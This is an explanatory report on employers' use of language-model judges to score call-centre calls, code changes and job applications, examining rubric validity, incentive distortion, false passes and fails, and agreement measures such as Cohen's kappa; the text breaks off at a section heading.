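# AI Graders of Human Work: Do Their Scores Match What Employers Value?

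## How language models grade people's work

Employers have begun to use large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, to grade people's work calls, code and job applications. On 8 October 2026 The Guardian reported, citing a whistleblower, that Co-op Legal Services, a British firm that advises people on probate, wills and estates, was recording its client calls and scoring them with a system from ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI. The system assesses more than 50 aspects of each call, according to Rose (2026), in *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls*. Managers use the resulting pass and fail marks and a percentage to analyse how employees are performing.

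Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call, partly to boost sales (bdnews24.com, *Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call*, 2026). Some of the callers are recently bereaved. At the time of the report, the scoring had begun within the previous two months and covered dozens of staff. A whistleblower called the system "oppressive and dystopian". A member of staff, speaking anonymously, said it was "different from occasionally being listened to for compliance purposes" because the software now monitors every word.

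The company rejected the criticism, saying that the tool supports staff and does not make decisions. Caoilionn Hurley, managing director of Co-op Life Services, said that reviewing every conversation allows better-informed coaching and that human judgement remains central to the work, according to Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026). Rose adds that the firm had received no formal grievances about the system, though two months is a short time to collect any. The two accounts are compatible, because a manager can make the decision and still rely on the tool for nearly everything they know about a call that no colleague heard. The public argument was mostly about being watched and hardly touched on whether the 50-odd marks were right.

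A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and then produces new text piece by piece, adding a likely continuation each time. Further training makes it follow instructions. An LLM judge is an LLM that receives a piece of human work and a rubric (a written list of questions or criteria) and returns a score or verdict. Simpler call-monitoring software searches for set phrases, but an LLM judge can apply a question written in ordinary English. If the question is whether the call handler checked the caller's identity, it can count "could I take your date of birth?" as a yes even if nobody listed that phrase. However, its only information about what a particular employer wants is the text that somebody supplies.

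### One call, from recording to pay

Speech-recognition software first turns the recording into a transcript, which loses the speaker's tone. "I'm sorry for your loss" reads the same whether the agent sounded kind or bored. Genesys, a supplier of call-centre software, tells customers in its guide *AI scoring best practices* that scoring uses only the transcript and the evaluation form, not tone, attitude or the length of the call.

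The next step is the rubric, which typically asks whether the call handler greeted the customer or acknowledged the customer's concern. Both examples come from *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026), a study by staff of Observe.AI, a firm in this business. Each question can include instructions. *Evaluate performance using generative AI (preview)*, documentation from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, suggests specifying, for instance, that the call handler must ask for a membership ID and postal code before dealing with the customer's questions. It advises against highly subjective questions, such as whether the call handler was attentive. If an instruction puts "Have a nice day" in double quotation marks, the software looks for those exact words, so a call handler who wishes the customer a nice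 afternoon gets no credit.

The software then sends the transcript, the question and the instructions to the model, which returns an answer, usually yes or no. Amazon's product also gives a justification and references to the relevant points in the transcript, so a manager can look them up.

Google Cloud's *Quality AI basics* gives an example of how answers become points, using a rubric of ten yes-or-no questions worth one point each. A call gets seven yeses, two noes and one "not applicable". The software excludes the "not applicable" question and reports a score of seven out of nine, or 78 per cent.

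Employers can give some questions more weight than others. AWS's *Amazon Connect Customer now supports points-based scoring in performance evaluations* (2026) gives the example of 40 points for resolving the customer's problem, 20 for compliance and 10 for a proper greeting. On that scale, a call handler who misses only the greeting earns 60 points, while one who fails only to resolve the problem earns 30. With equal weights, they would get the same score. Employers may also set a minimum passing score, as in Kore.ai's *Agent Scorecards*.

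Finally, a manager sees the scores on a dashboard. Google Cloud's software shows each call handler's average score across all their conversations. The manager can overrule any answer, and the software recalculates the score and keeps the corrected answer as an example for improving the model.

The employer decides what happens after a score is given, which may be a coaching session or a change in pay. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues write that evaluation scores directly influence pay and promotion. In *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026), union representatives in British call centres said that metrics from software that rates the sentiment of calls can move variable pay by up to 40 per cent. Discipline is an older use of call data, and *Surveillance and Algorithmic Control in the Call Center* (Christl, 2023) described employers using the data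 to rate, rank and discipline workers.

### From a few calls to all of them

Call centres had people grade calls long before language models could do it. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues report that manual review typically covered less than 5 per cent of calls. AWS's *Amazon Connect now provides metrics on completion of agent performance evaluations* (2025) gives five evaluations per call handler per month as an example policy. Amazon had already begun offering automatic evaluation of "any or all" interactions, which it announced in *Amazon Connect Contact Lens now automates agent performance evaluations using generative AI* (2024).

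Scoring every call almost eliminates one unfairness of sampling, which is that a worker's score depends partly on which calls are picked. Suppose a call handler does a good job on 80 per cent of calls. If a supervisor picks five at random, there is about a one-in-three chance that all five are good, and about a one-in-four chance that no more than three are. The same person could look flawless in March and poor in April without any change in their work.

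Averaging scores over hundreds of calls doesn't correct a mistake the LLM judge makes consistently. If the judge scores a regional phrase as rude, it will tend to do so in call after call, and averaging will only make the wrong score look steadier. Such mistakes may also be harder to catch, because under sampling a person listened to every scored call, whereas now nobody has listened to most of them unless someone goes back to check.

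Grading every call instead of a sample also produces many more verdicts. If a call handler takes ten long calls a day, 20 days a month, and the rubric has 50 questions, grading five sampled calls would produce 250 answers a month, while grading all 200 would produce 10,000.

Some of those answers will be wrong. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging Tasks?* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) tested 22 models on real calls from Dialpad, the phone-software company where the researchers work. The models answered one set of yes-or-no questions about service quality and another about whether the call handler had carried out a required step, such as verifying the caller's identity. The strongest models matched the reference answer 86 to 88 per cent of the time. At that rate, a 50-question rubric would yield six or seven wrong answers per call. Co-op uses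 different questions and a different model, so its error rate could be higher or lower. The tested models were also fairly small or cheap, though such models are the obvious choice for processing every call.

Nine of the 22 were "decision models", which pick from a fixed list of answers and give each a probability. On the same two sets of questions, three of the nine were right 91 to 96 per cent of the time when they gave their chosen answer a probability of at least 0.9. A firm could partly remedy the problem by accepting those answers and sending the rest to a stronger model, as Laskar and colleagues propose, or to a person.

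### Code, job applications and the people involved

In code review, a colleague reads a proposed change to a program before it joins the shared code. Many companies require this, and an LLM judge can do some of the reading. It receives the altered lines, some of the surrounding code and a description of the change's purpose. The rubric might cover whether the change does what the description promises, whether it comes with tests and whether it opens a security hole. The judge then approves the change or sends it back with comments. This is feedback on one change, and it becomes a grade on the programmer only if the employer counts rejections per person. Unlike with calls, the employer can also run the code to see whether it works.

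In hiring, the work is a CV, a written answer or the transcript of a recorded interview. The rubric comes from the job description and lists criteria such as a qualification, years of experience or an example of having led a team. The software ranks applicants by score, and a recruiter may never open the lowest-ranked applications. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Manager in the Machine* (2026) cites a Stanford study of 4 million applications that one vendor's algorithm screened for 156 employers. That algorithm may not have been a language model, but a language model could be used in the same way. When employers share software, an applicant it marks down at one firm can be scored by it again at the next.

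The employer chooses the tool and usually writes the rubric. A software provider builds the system, sometimes on another company's model, and may also write part of the rubric. Google Cloud, for example, offers ready-made questions whose wording and answer choices the employer can't edit. The EU's AI Act places duties on both the software supplier, which it calls the provider, and the employer, which it calls the deployer. A manager or recruiter acts on the score. The worker or applicant may learn the score, or the reasons for it, or neither. If the score is wrong, the fault may lie with the model, the provider's software, the employer's question or the manager who relied on the score, and the worker would have difficulty telling which.

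### How common it is

No good count of LLM judges exists. The available surveys measure broader things, and the answers depend a lot on whom the researchers asked.

In 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, published a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. About 90 per cent of those in the United States said their firm had software for evaluating workers. The average for France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 35 per cent, and the figure for Japan was 11 per cent. "Evaluating" here covers setting targets, rewarding good performance, penalising poor performance and keeping a leaderboard, and much of this software uses no AI. Fifty-five per cent of US firms monitor conversations, which is closer to the Co-op's practice, according to TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a trade union body's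 summary of the same survey.

Workers report less of it than managers do. *A new world of work*, from Eurofound, the EU's agency for working conditions, reports that 17 per cent of workers surveyed in 2024 said a computer program monitors their performance to some or a large extent. In financial services, 35 per cent said so. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, puts 9 per cent of EU workers in a group that faces both automatic evaluation and monitoring of their computer use, calls or emails. It found automatic evaluation most common among clerical workers. Much of the gap between managers' and workers' answers probably arises because a firm counts as a user even if it has only one tool in one department.

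Managers also use chatbots outside formal scoring systems. In a survey of 1,000 managers by the company Headway, 33 per cent had used AI to write feedback or prepare a performance review, according to TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review* (October 2026). A similar survey a year earlier had found 41 per cent. Two commercial surveys are weak evidence of a decline, and drafting a review is different from scoring the work.

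### False fails and false passes

An accuracy figure such as 87 per cent combines two kinds of mistake that harm very different people. The judge can mark good work as failing, which is a false fail, or mark failing work as good, which is a false pass. Studies of code review call these false rejection and false acceptance. The invented counts below cover 1,000 calls and one rubric question, whether the call handler checked the caller's identity.

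| | Judge says pass | Judge says fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call handler checked identity | 810 | 90 (false fails) | 900 |
| Call handler did not check | 40 (false passes) | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The judge is right on 870 of the 1,000 calls, an accuracy of 87 per cent. A judge that passed every call would have an accuracy of 90 per cent but catch none of the 100 real lapses. The judge fails only one in ten of the 900 calls with a proper check, but because proper checks are so common, those 90 calls make up most of its 150 fails. A manager who reprimanded someone for every fail would be wrong three times in five. The judge also misses 40 of the 100 real lapses.

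Whether a false fail or a false pass matters more depends on the setting. On a probate call, a call handler loses points and perhaps pay over a false fail, while a false pass can expose a client's affairs to an impostor. In code review, a false fail usually takes up some hours of a programmer's time, and a false pass can put a fault into a product that customers use. Hiring is more difficult because the employer sees only the false passes. A weak candidate's shortcomings will show on the job sooner or later, but a strong candidate whom the software rejects goes to work somewhere else, and the employer's records contain nothing to suggest that the score was wrong.

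## What the employer wants, what the rubric says and what the score counts

It is easy to write a rubric question about whether a call handler checked the caller's identity, because the employer wants the check done and the transcript usually shows whether it happened. Most of what an employer wants from a call is harder to write down. A Co-op Legal Services spokesman, quoted by Rose, said the firm aimed to give clients "expert support combined with empathy and understanding" at a difficult time. Someone had to turn that goal into 50-odd items that software can mark as pass or fail.

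Three things can go wrong between a goal like this and a decision about a member of staff. The rubric may not capture what the employer wants the work to achieve. The LLM judge may misapply the rubric. The manager may then conclude something about the person that the verdicts don't support. The accuracy that Laskar and colleagues measured concerns only the second problem, how well a model applies the questions it is given. Even a judge with a perfect result on that test could be applying the wrong questions, and a manager could still misread its answers.

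Closing the gap between the rubric and the score can widen the gap between the rubric and what the employer wants. AWS's advice to avoid subjective questions makes sense if the goal is consistent answers, but the employer may want a subjective quality such as attentiveness. A question about whether the call handler used the customer's name is easier to answer, but it is a poor substitute for assessing attentiveness.

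Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion drawn from it. Suppose two equally good call handlers both score 90 per cent on routine enquiries and 60 per cent on disputed estates, where callers are angry and one call rarely settles anything. The first handler's calls are four-fifths routine and average 84 per cent. The supervisor trusts the second handler with the disputes, so only one-fifth of that handler's calls are routine, and they average 66 per cent. Every verdict on a call may be right, but a manager who pays the first handler more for being better at the job has made a mistake. The same scores might work well for choosing which calls to discuss in a coaching session.

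### What a rubric leaves out and what it lets in

Psychologists who study work ran into this problem a century ago, when they began testing job applicants. To find out whether a test picks good workers, they need a separate measure of good work, which they call the criterion. Finding an adequate one has proved so hard that they call the difficulty "the criterion problem". *The theory and classification of criterion bias* (Brogden and Taylor, 1950) sorts the ways a criterion can be flawed, and *Criterion Theory and Development* (SIOP, 2024), a teaching text from the American society for this branch of psychology, adapts its list.

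A rubric is deficient if it omits something that matters. For example, a rubric for probate calls is deficient if it doesn't ask whether the advice was correct. A rubric is contaminated if it includes something that doesn't matter, such as a point for saying the firm's name twice. One rubric can easily have both faults. The weights may also be wrong, so that a proper greeting counts for as much as a solved problem. Or the units may be unequal. A rise from 50 to 60 per cent might mean that a call handler has begun to solve people's problems, while a rise from 90 to 100 might mean that the same person has begun to say goodbye properly.

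Contamination can also come from the people who check a score. SIOP gives the example of a supervisor who learns that an employee did very well on a reasoning test and then rates that employee's decisions more highly. A manager who sees the LLM judge's percentage before forming an opinion could be influenced in the same way. If the manager's rating then matches the judge's, the manager may have copied it.

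A measure can look very good before anyone compares it with the work itself. During the Second World War, psychologists in the US Army's air force admitted 1,311 applicants to pilot training regardless of their test results, according to the National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991). The tests predicted success in training very well. Everyone in the lowest of nine score bands failed the course, compared with 23.9 per cent of those in the highest.

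Navy psychologists under Captain John Jenkins wanted to know whether their tests also picked out good combat pilots. They asked 2,872 experienced pilots in the Pacific to name two men they would gladly fly with and two they would not want beside them. None of the tests predicted these nominations "to any marked degree". The Army compared its tests with other evidence, including photographs of bombing strikes, and came to the same conclusion. Some of this failure is statistical, because the weakest candidates never reached combat and it is harder to predict differences among people who have all passed the same selection. Pilots may also have nominated their friends. Even so, success in training was a much poorer stand-in for success in combat than the Navy and the Army needed.

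Outside the military, employers who turn to an LLM judge are usually replacing another flawed measure, the supervisor's rating, which is cheap and sounds plausible. The National Research Council describes the familiar problems that supervisors are lenient, give everyone similar marks, and let a general impression of a person influence the marks for supposedly separate qualities. Psychologists spent decades redesigning rating forms and training raters, but precision did not improve dramatically.

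### Rewarding one thing and hoping for another

A deficient rubric does limited harm while nobody acts on its scores, but once pay or promotion depends on them, people have a reason to change how they work. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 article, describes an American insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers who received too little complained, but most of those who received too much did not. Staff often could not tell from the doctor's statement which of two operations a patient had had, and writing to ask would have hurt their figures for paying claims within two days. New employees soon learned the office rule of paying when in doubt.

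The company recorded every complaint correctly, but its measure missed half of the errors the company cared about. It also gave outstanding workers a 5 per cent rise and nearly everyone else 4 per cent, but withheld the whole rise from anyone absent or late three times in six months. As a result, it got good attendance, but many employees were indifferent to the extra 1 per cent for outstanding work.

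Kerr argues that such failures happen partly because managers like simple, countable standards, and partly because some parts of a job are much easier to see than others. Scoring every call makes more of the job visible, but unevenly, since a transcript records all of the words and very little else.

Paying for only the visible part of a job can make the rest worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In their model, a worker divides limited attention among several tasks, and giving more attention to one makes the others harder to do. A bonus for the measured task makes the worker try harder, but it also draws attention away from whatever the employer can't measure. Their example is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test results. Opponents feared that teachers would drill basic skills and give up on curiosity, creative thinking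 and clear writing.

The model supports those opponents to a surprising degree. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the bonus should be on any other task that competes with it for attention. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even when the employer has a good, objective measure of some of the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this may be why so many employees earn a flat salary. They note that a magazine may pay a freelancer by the word but pay a staff reporter a fixed wage, which is consistent with the theory but doesn't test it.

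They also suggest dividing the work so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. A probate firm could give simple status enquiries to a team with a scored target, and conversations with the newly bereaved to a team without one.

### How much a distorted score costs

A simpler model quantifies the damage. The economist George Baker used it in papers from 2000 and 2002 to show what makes a performance measure good. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) gives the derivation, and *Formal Measures in Informal Management* (Gibbons and Kaplan, 2015) credits the basic model to Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie.

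A call handler divides effort between solving the caller's problem (a₁) and sounding warm (a₂). The work is worth f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ to the employer, where a = (a₁, a₂) and f holds the employer's true weights. The score is g·a, where g holds the weights that actually earn points. The employer pays a salary plus b for each point. The burden of effort on the call handler is ½(a₁² + a₂²), so each extra unit of either kind is harder than the one before.

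The call handler chooses a to make b(g·a) − ½|a|² as large as possible. One more unit of problem-solving earns bg₁ and costs a₁, so it pays to continue until a₁ = bg₁. The same reasoning gives a₂ = bg₂. Together:

a = bg

The employer's true weights, f, appear nowhere in this result. Effort follows the points.

The employer sets b to maximise the surplus, which is the value of the work minus the cost of the effort. That cost matters to the employer because the salary has to be high enough for someone to take the job. Putting a = bg into f·a − ½|a|² gives:

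surplus = b(f·g) − ½b²|g|²

This is largest when b = f·g/|g|², where it equals (f·g)²/(2|g|²). If the employer could simply dictate effort, the best choice would be a = f, with a surplus of ½|f|². Dividing the attainable surplus by this ideal one gives:

share = (f·g)²/(|f|²|g|²) = cos²θ

where θ is the angle between f and g. If the two sets of weights point the same way, the employer can get everything. If they are at right angles, paying for the score achieves nothing.

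Now suppose solving the problem is worth three times as much as sounding warm, so f = (3, 1), but the rubric reverses these weights, so g = (1, 3). Then f·g = 6 and |g|² = 10, so the best bonus is 0.6 per point. That bonus produces a surplus of 1.8 out of a possible 5, or 36 per cent.

If the rubric were perfectly matched, the right bonus would be 1. An employer who trusted this rubric and paid 1 would get work worth 6, up from 3.6, but the effort would cost 5, up from 1.8, leaving a surplus of only 1. Nearly all of that 5 would go toward sounding warm. The average score would still rise from 6 to 10, so a manager watching the dashboard would think the bonus was a success. At any bonus above 1.2, the employer would do better to pay a flat salary.

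The same formula can compare different faults in a rubric. The table adds a third activity, reciting set phrases, which has no value to the employer.

| Fault in the rubric | Points for solving, warmth, set phrases | Best surplus | Share of the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 1, 0 | 5.0 | 100% |
| Leaves out warmth | 1, 0, 0 | 4.5 | 90% |
| Weights solving and warmth equally | 1, 1, 0 | 4.0 | 80% |
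| Also counts set phrases | 3, 1, 3 | 2.6 | 53% |
| Reverses the weights | 1, 3, 0 | 1.8 | 36% |

With these numbers, an employer that can't measure warmth properly does better to leave it out of the score than to give it too much weight. Leaving out the more valuable activity would be far worse. Multiplying every weight by ten has no effect, because the employer can cut the bonus to match.

A more accurate judge doesn't help either if it only applies the wrong weights more faithfully. Random errors have no effect in this version of the model because it assumes the worker doesn't mind risk, though a real call handler who loses a month's bonus to bad luck will mind a great deal. Systematic errors can change g. For example, if the judge regularly misses apologies in a regional dialect, speakers of that dialect earn fewer points for apologising.

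Gibbons also concludes from Baker's work that a measure can correlate closely with value and still be a bad basis for pay. His example is a company's earnings and its share price. Both rise and fall with the economy, but a manager paid on earnings has reason to neglect the long term. In a call centre, easy calls probably produce both high scores and satisfied customers. Scores and satisfaction would then correlate even if staff who tried to raise their scores did so only by using set phrases.

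The 36 per cent figure is based on invented weights, so it isn't a forecast for any real call centre. Nobody can observe an employer's true weights directly, though an auditor can try to estimate them. The formula also assumes that effort on one activity doesn't make the other harder, which Gibbons notes is a simplification made for convenience. If the activities compete for attention, as Holmstrom and Milgrom describe, a lopsided rubric would do more harm.

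In the model, however, workers care only about pay and effort. Many people try to solve a caller's problem because someone needs help, and an employer can look for such people. Chaigneau (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, shows that a firm does best to hire managers who favour the badly measured part of the job, because it can then reward the well-measured part strongly without fearing that they will neglect the rest. The result is about managers who allocate resources, but it would make sense for call handlers too.

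An employer can also use judgement alongside the score. Gibbons reports that at Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer known for piece rates, about half of a worker's pay was a bonus that depended on the supervisor's opinion of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008), a chapter replying to the literature that followed Kerr, argues that management writers had come to treat measurement and reward as enough to get the behaviour a company wants, and had stopped looking at its other means of influence.

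### Good work that scores badly

Suppose a widow rings about her husband's will and starts to cry. One call handler says "I'm sorry for your loss" and asks for the date of birth. Another stays silent for half a minute and then says there is no hurry. If the rubric requires the handler to express condolences, an LLM judge would be correct to pass the first handler and fail the second. A human grader with the same transcript and rubric would probably do the same. But Rose quotes the Co-op as wanting "empathy" to remain "at the heart of the support we provide", and a firm with that aim would surely prefer the second call.

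Adding a question about whether the call handler gave the caller time helps only if the judge can see how long the pauses were. A transcript with time stamps would show a 30-second gap, but someone would have to listen to the call to tell whether the call handler was giving the caller time or looking for a form. Until someone does, the firm may do better to teach condolences but leave them out of the score, as with warmth in the table.

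A programmer submits a change that works as described, comes with tests and opens no security hole, but is so tangled that nobody else can safely alter it. It gets full marks on a rubric limited to those three points, and running the code confirms that it works. Problems like this often show up later, in this case after a year, when a colleague has to change the code. By then the programmer has long since received credit for it.

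Holmstrom and Milgrom analyse an older version of this problem, in which factory workers paid by the piece wear out the machines. They argue that an employer who can't observe how a shared asset's condition changes should tie pay only weakly to output. Shared code is an asset of this kind. The employer could add a question about readability to the rubric, but the surest evidence that others can maintain the code is that someone else has maintained it, which takes time to gather.

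Suppose a firm wants to hire someone who can run a busy office, and its rubric asks for five years in a management post. One applicant spent eight years as a ship's cook and then kept a family business going through a parent's illness. The judge finds no management post on the CV and awards no points, which is correct under the rubric. But years in a management post are only a stand-in for the ability to run things, and they work worst as a measure for people with unusual careers.

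Baker's model applies less directly here because applicants can't change their past to suit the rubric, though they can reword their CVs. The firm is trying to predict who will do well, so the correlation between score and later performance does matter. But the firm will see that performance only for the people it hires. The National Research Council quotes the psychologist Rains Wallace, who warned his colleagues in 1964 that they were helping companies turn people away with no evidence that those people would have done any worse than the ones hired.

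### Employers who have not made up their minds

All of this assumes that the employer has a single intended value, f, for the score to match, which may not be true. If there is no single f, the angle between f and g has no definite size. A sales director and a head of compliance could listen to the same call and disagree about whether it was good, without either being mistaken. *The Criterion Problem* (Austin and Villanova, 1992), a review of 75 years of research, describes a growing recognition that people view job performance from several perspectives and with competing values.

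Even when managers disagree like this, some rubrics are better than others. Suppose one manager's weights are (3, 1) and another's are (1, 3). A rubric that copies the second manager's weights gives that manager 100 per cent of the ideal and the first only 36. Equal weights give each of them 80 per cent. The managers can therefore agree on a tolerable rubric without resolving their disagreement, but the more they disagree, the less anyone's pay should depend on the scores it produces.

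A deeper objection is that people often don't know what they want until they see examples. Shreya Shankar and colleagues named this "criteria drift" in 2024, after studying people who grade the output of language models. The graders needed criteria to grade, but they worked out those criteria partly by grading. They weren't judging employees' work, but a supervisor writing a rubric for calls from grieving people probably can't foresee every kind of call any better than those graders could foresee every kind of output.

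If a supervisor changes the rubric after the first hundred calls, the workers who handled those calls have scores based on a standard the supervisor has since dropped. A careful employer would develop the rubric on trial calls that don't count toward anyone's score, revise it until it stops needing changes, and regrade earlier calls whenever it does change. Revision is healthy, and an employer that has never changed its rubric in response to real calls has probably not reviewed many of them.

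In a part of their article that they call speculative, Gibbons and Kaplan suggest that managers who lack an agreed strategy can reach one by building their own scorecard, because they have to argue about what to include and why. Measures that the managers chose themselves may therefore work better than a technically superior set from outside. The evidence is thin. It is mostly a speech by Brian Baker, an executive at the oil company Mobil, who said after six years with such a scorecard that a competitor could take it and get no benefit. But if Gibbons and Kaplan are right, an employer that uses a supplier's ready-made questions skips the discussion in which it would have worked out what it wanted.

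### Aims that do not deserve to be matched

A different objection is that even if an employer knows what it wants, other people may have no reason to want the score to reflect it. The Co-op reportedly uses its system partly to increase sales, and some of the callers are recently bereaved. Nothing published shows that Co-op staff press these callers to buy, and there is nothing wrong with offering a relevant service to someone who needs it. But an employer could want staff to apply that pressure, and an LLM judge could measure it accurately.

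Kerr lists hypocrisy among the causes of bad reward systems. Sometimes the organisation is getting the behaviour it really wants, whatever it says in public. If a firm speaks of empathy but its rubric gives most of its points for mentioning the funeral plan, the rubric may be a poor match for the firm's aims, or a good match for aims the firm would rather not state. The rubric and the pay rules are better evidence of those aims than the press statement, which is one reason to let staff and regulators read them.

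When an employer's aim is bad, scoring that closely matches it makes matters worse. Suppose that answering a client's question and pressing the client to buy are each worth 1 to a firm per unit of effort, and that the firm uses a rubric with the same weights and a bonus of 1. The call handler puts one unit of effort into each. The firm's surplus is 2 minus an effort cost of 1, which is the most it could get. If each unit of pressure also costs the client 2, the total surplus for everyone is minus 1. A flat salary, or a judge unable to detect a sales pitch, would have done less harm.

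Sometimes the employer suffers too. Sears, the American retailer, once paid its car mechanics according to the profit on repairs that customers agreed to. As Gibbons recounts, mechanics misled customers into unnecessary repairs, and by the time Sears dropped the scheme in 1992, California officials were preparing to shut its repair business across the state. Sears wanted profitable repairs, but it presumably also wanted to keep its customers and stay open, and the mechanics' commission didn't depend on either.

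Firms do not always bear the consequences of the harm they do, so the employer's long-term interest can't be the only test. Regulators and the law limit what an employer may reward. The Co-op firm told Rose that its system helps it to meet its obligations to the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which oversees legal services firms in England and Wales. Within those limits, an employer is entitled to decide what good work is, and a score can fairly be judged by how well it follows that decision. A union may still object to AI scoring even when the score follows the decision well. *Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call* quotes John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union as saying that "unaccountable computer systems should not be people's managers".

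## Agreement with human graders, and why it is not enough

The most common test of an LLM judge is to have a person grade the same work with the same rubric and count how often the two verdicts match. This percentage agreement is easy to calculate but can mislead, because two graders who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time, even if they grade carelessly.

Suppose a supervisor and an LLM judge each grade 100 calls on one question. Both pass 85 calls and both fail 5. The judge passes 5 calls that the supervisor fails, and fails 5 that the supervisor passes. They agree on 90 per cent of the calls, but the judge failed only half of the 10 calls that the supervisor failed.

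Cohen's kappa exposes the weakness by allowing for the agreement that two graders would reach by luck. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, a study of LLM judges from the chipmaker Nvidia, give the formula:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, here 0.90. Pₑ is the agreement expected if both graders had assigned passes and fails at random, at their actual rates. Each passed 90 per cent of the calls, so by chance they would both pass a call 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of the time and both fail it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of the time. That makes Pₑ 0.82, and kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44.

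A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Researchers often describe the values in between with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". These labels are only a convention, and in this example a judge in "moderate" agreement with the supervisor misses half of the failures.

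A judge cannot get a high kappa by passing everybody. In the earlier example of 1,000 identity checks, a judge that passed every call was right more often than the one that caught 60 of the 100 lapses, but its kappa was 0, while the other judge's was 0.41.

However, kappa also depends on how common failures are. A judge that gives the right verdict on nine in ten good calls and nine in ten bad ones has a kappa of 0.80 if half of the calls are bad, but 0.59 if one in ten is bad. A kappa measured on trainees therefore can't be compared with one measured on experienced staff, who fail less often. Publishing the four counts (both pass, both fail and the two kinds of disagreement) is more useful, because anyone can use them to work out the agreement, the kappa and the share of failures caught.

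Some studies report a correlation instead, which measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Han and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that marks every answer 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with the human graders is 0.95, but its kappa is 0.45. An employer could use that judge to rank people, but it would fail many who deserved to pass if the pass mark were fixed.

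### Calls, conversations and a legal examination

Researchers at call-software firms began publishing on this use of language models only recently. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Ingle and others for the shift to automated grading. Their own 2026 study is mainly about bias, but it also reports how often each of 18 models correctly answered questions about calls. Accuracy ranged from 66 to 94 per cent, with an average of 82. On a 50-question rubric, the worst model would get 17 answers wrong per call and the best would get three wrong. An employer that knows only that its supplier uses "AI" doesn't know where in this range its grader falls. The percentages are also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the correct answers were yes.

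Some of the errors come from questions that are clear only to the person who wrote them. *What Question Did You Answer?* (2026), a study of call-centre grading, notes that experts struggle to put their criteria into words. Large models can often infer what is meant, but smaller and cheaper ones need it spelled out. The study's method infers from a model's answer which question it appears to have answered, then uses the difference between that question and the intended one to improve the instructions. Results improved on 8 of 12 questions, by up to 27.8 percentage points on a measure that gives rare verdicts as much weight as common ones. However, the criteria added to the instructions come from a larger model's reasoning, so an employer should read them before anyone's pay depends on them.

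Conversations that call for judgement are harder to score, including for people. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (Globerson, Keeling and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google Research, 188 paid American participants aged 18 to 25 worked with AI teammates on a debate or a science task, in chats of about half an hour. Two raters from New York University scored the transcripts for conflict resolution and project management from 1 to 4, or marked them as containing too little evidence. The raters had practised together for several rounds, but the kappas between them were still only 0.45 to 0.64. The LLM judge agreed with the raters about as well as they agreed with each other.

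The judge was more elaborate than a chatbot with a rubric. The model rated every remark 20 times, and the researchers fitted a statistical formula to the human ratings to turn those results into a score for the whole chat. They properly left each chat out of the fitting when they scored it, but the formula was still fitted to these raters' marks on the other chats. An employer would need its own set of graded conversations to copy this system. Paid strangers chatting with software also have less at stake than colleagues in a real dispute.

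The same researchers report higher agreement on a test of creativity, in which school students designed a news segment based on a short story. The kappa between the judge and trained experts was 0.66 on single items, which were scored from 0 to 2, and the correlation for students' total marks was 0.88. Errors on single items partly cancel out in a total, so the total can be more trustworthy than the item scores. This is a reason for managers not to treat a single failed item as established fact.

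A much worse result comes from Poland. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, entered three AI models in the qualifying examination for the National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. The written part asks candidates to draft a judgment, and the pass mark is 50 out of 100. The official committee and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, each marked the three scripts. GPT-4o used the committee's criteria and a correct legal analysis of the case.

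| Model that wrote the script | Committee's mark | LLM judge's mark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 |

The committee failed all three scripts, while the judge passed them comfortably. They differed most on the 30 points for citing the right legal provisions. The judge gave each script 28 of those points, and the committee gave each zero, partly because the scripts cited articles that did not exist or did not apply.

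The correlation between the two columns of marks is 0.80, the threshold Han and colleagues set for "very strong". Three scripts are far too few for a meaningful correlation, but they show how a judge can reach that threshold while getting every pass-or-fail decision wrong.

GPT-4o is an old model, and no human candidate wrote any of the scripts, so the result doesn't show how often a current judge would be wrong about an employer's staff. But newer models still bunch their marks. *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) collected 4,600 ratings that nine of them, including GPT-5.4, gave to job-interview answers. The ratings clustered so heavily that a five-point scale worked as if it had only about two grades. A recruiter who reads a 4 as clearly better than a 3 may be relying on a distinction that the judge hardly makes.

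### Figures from people with something to sell

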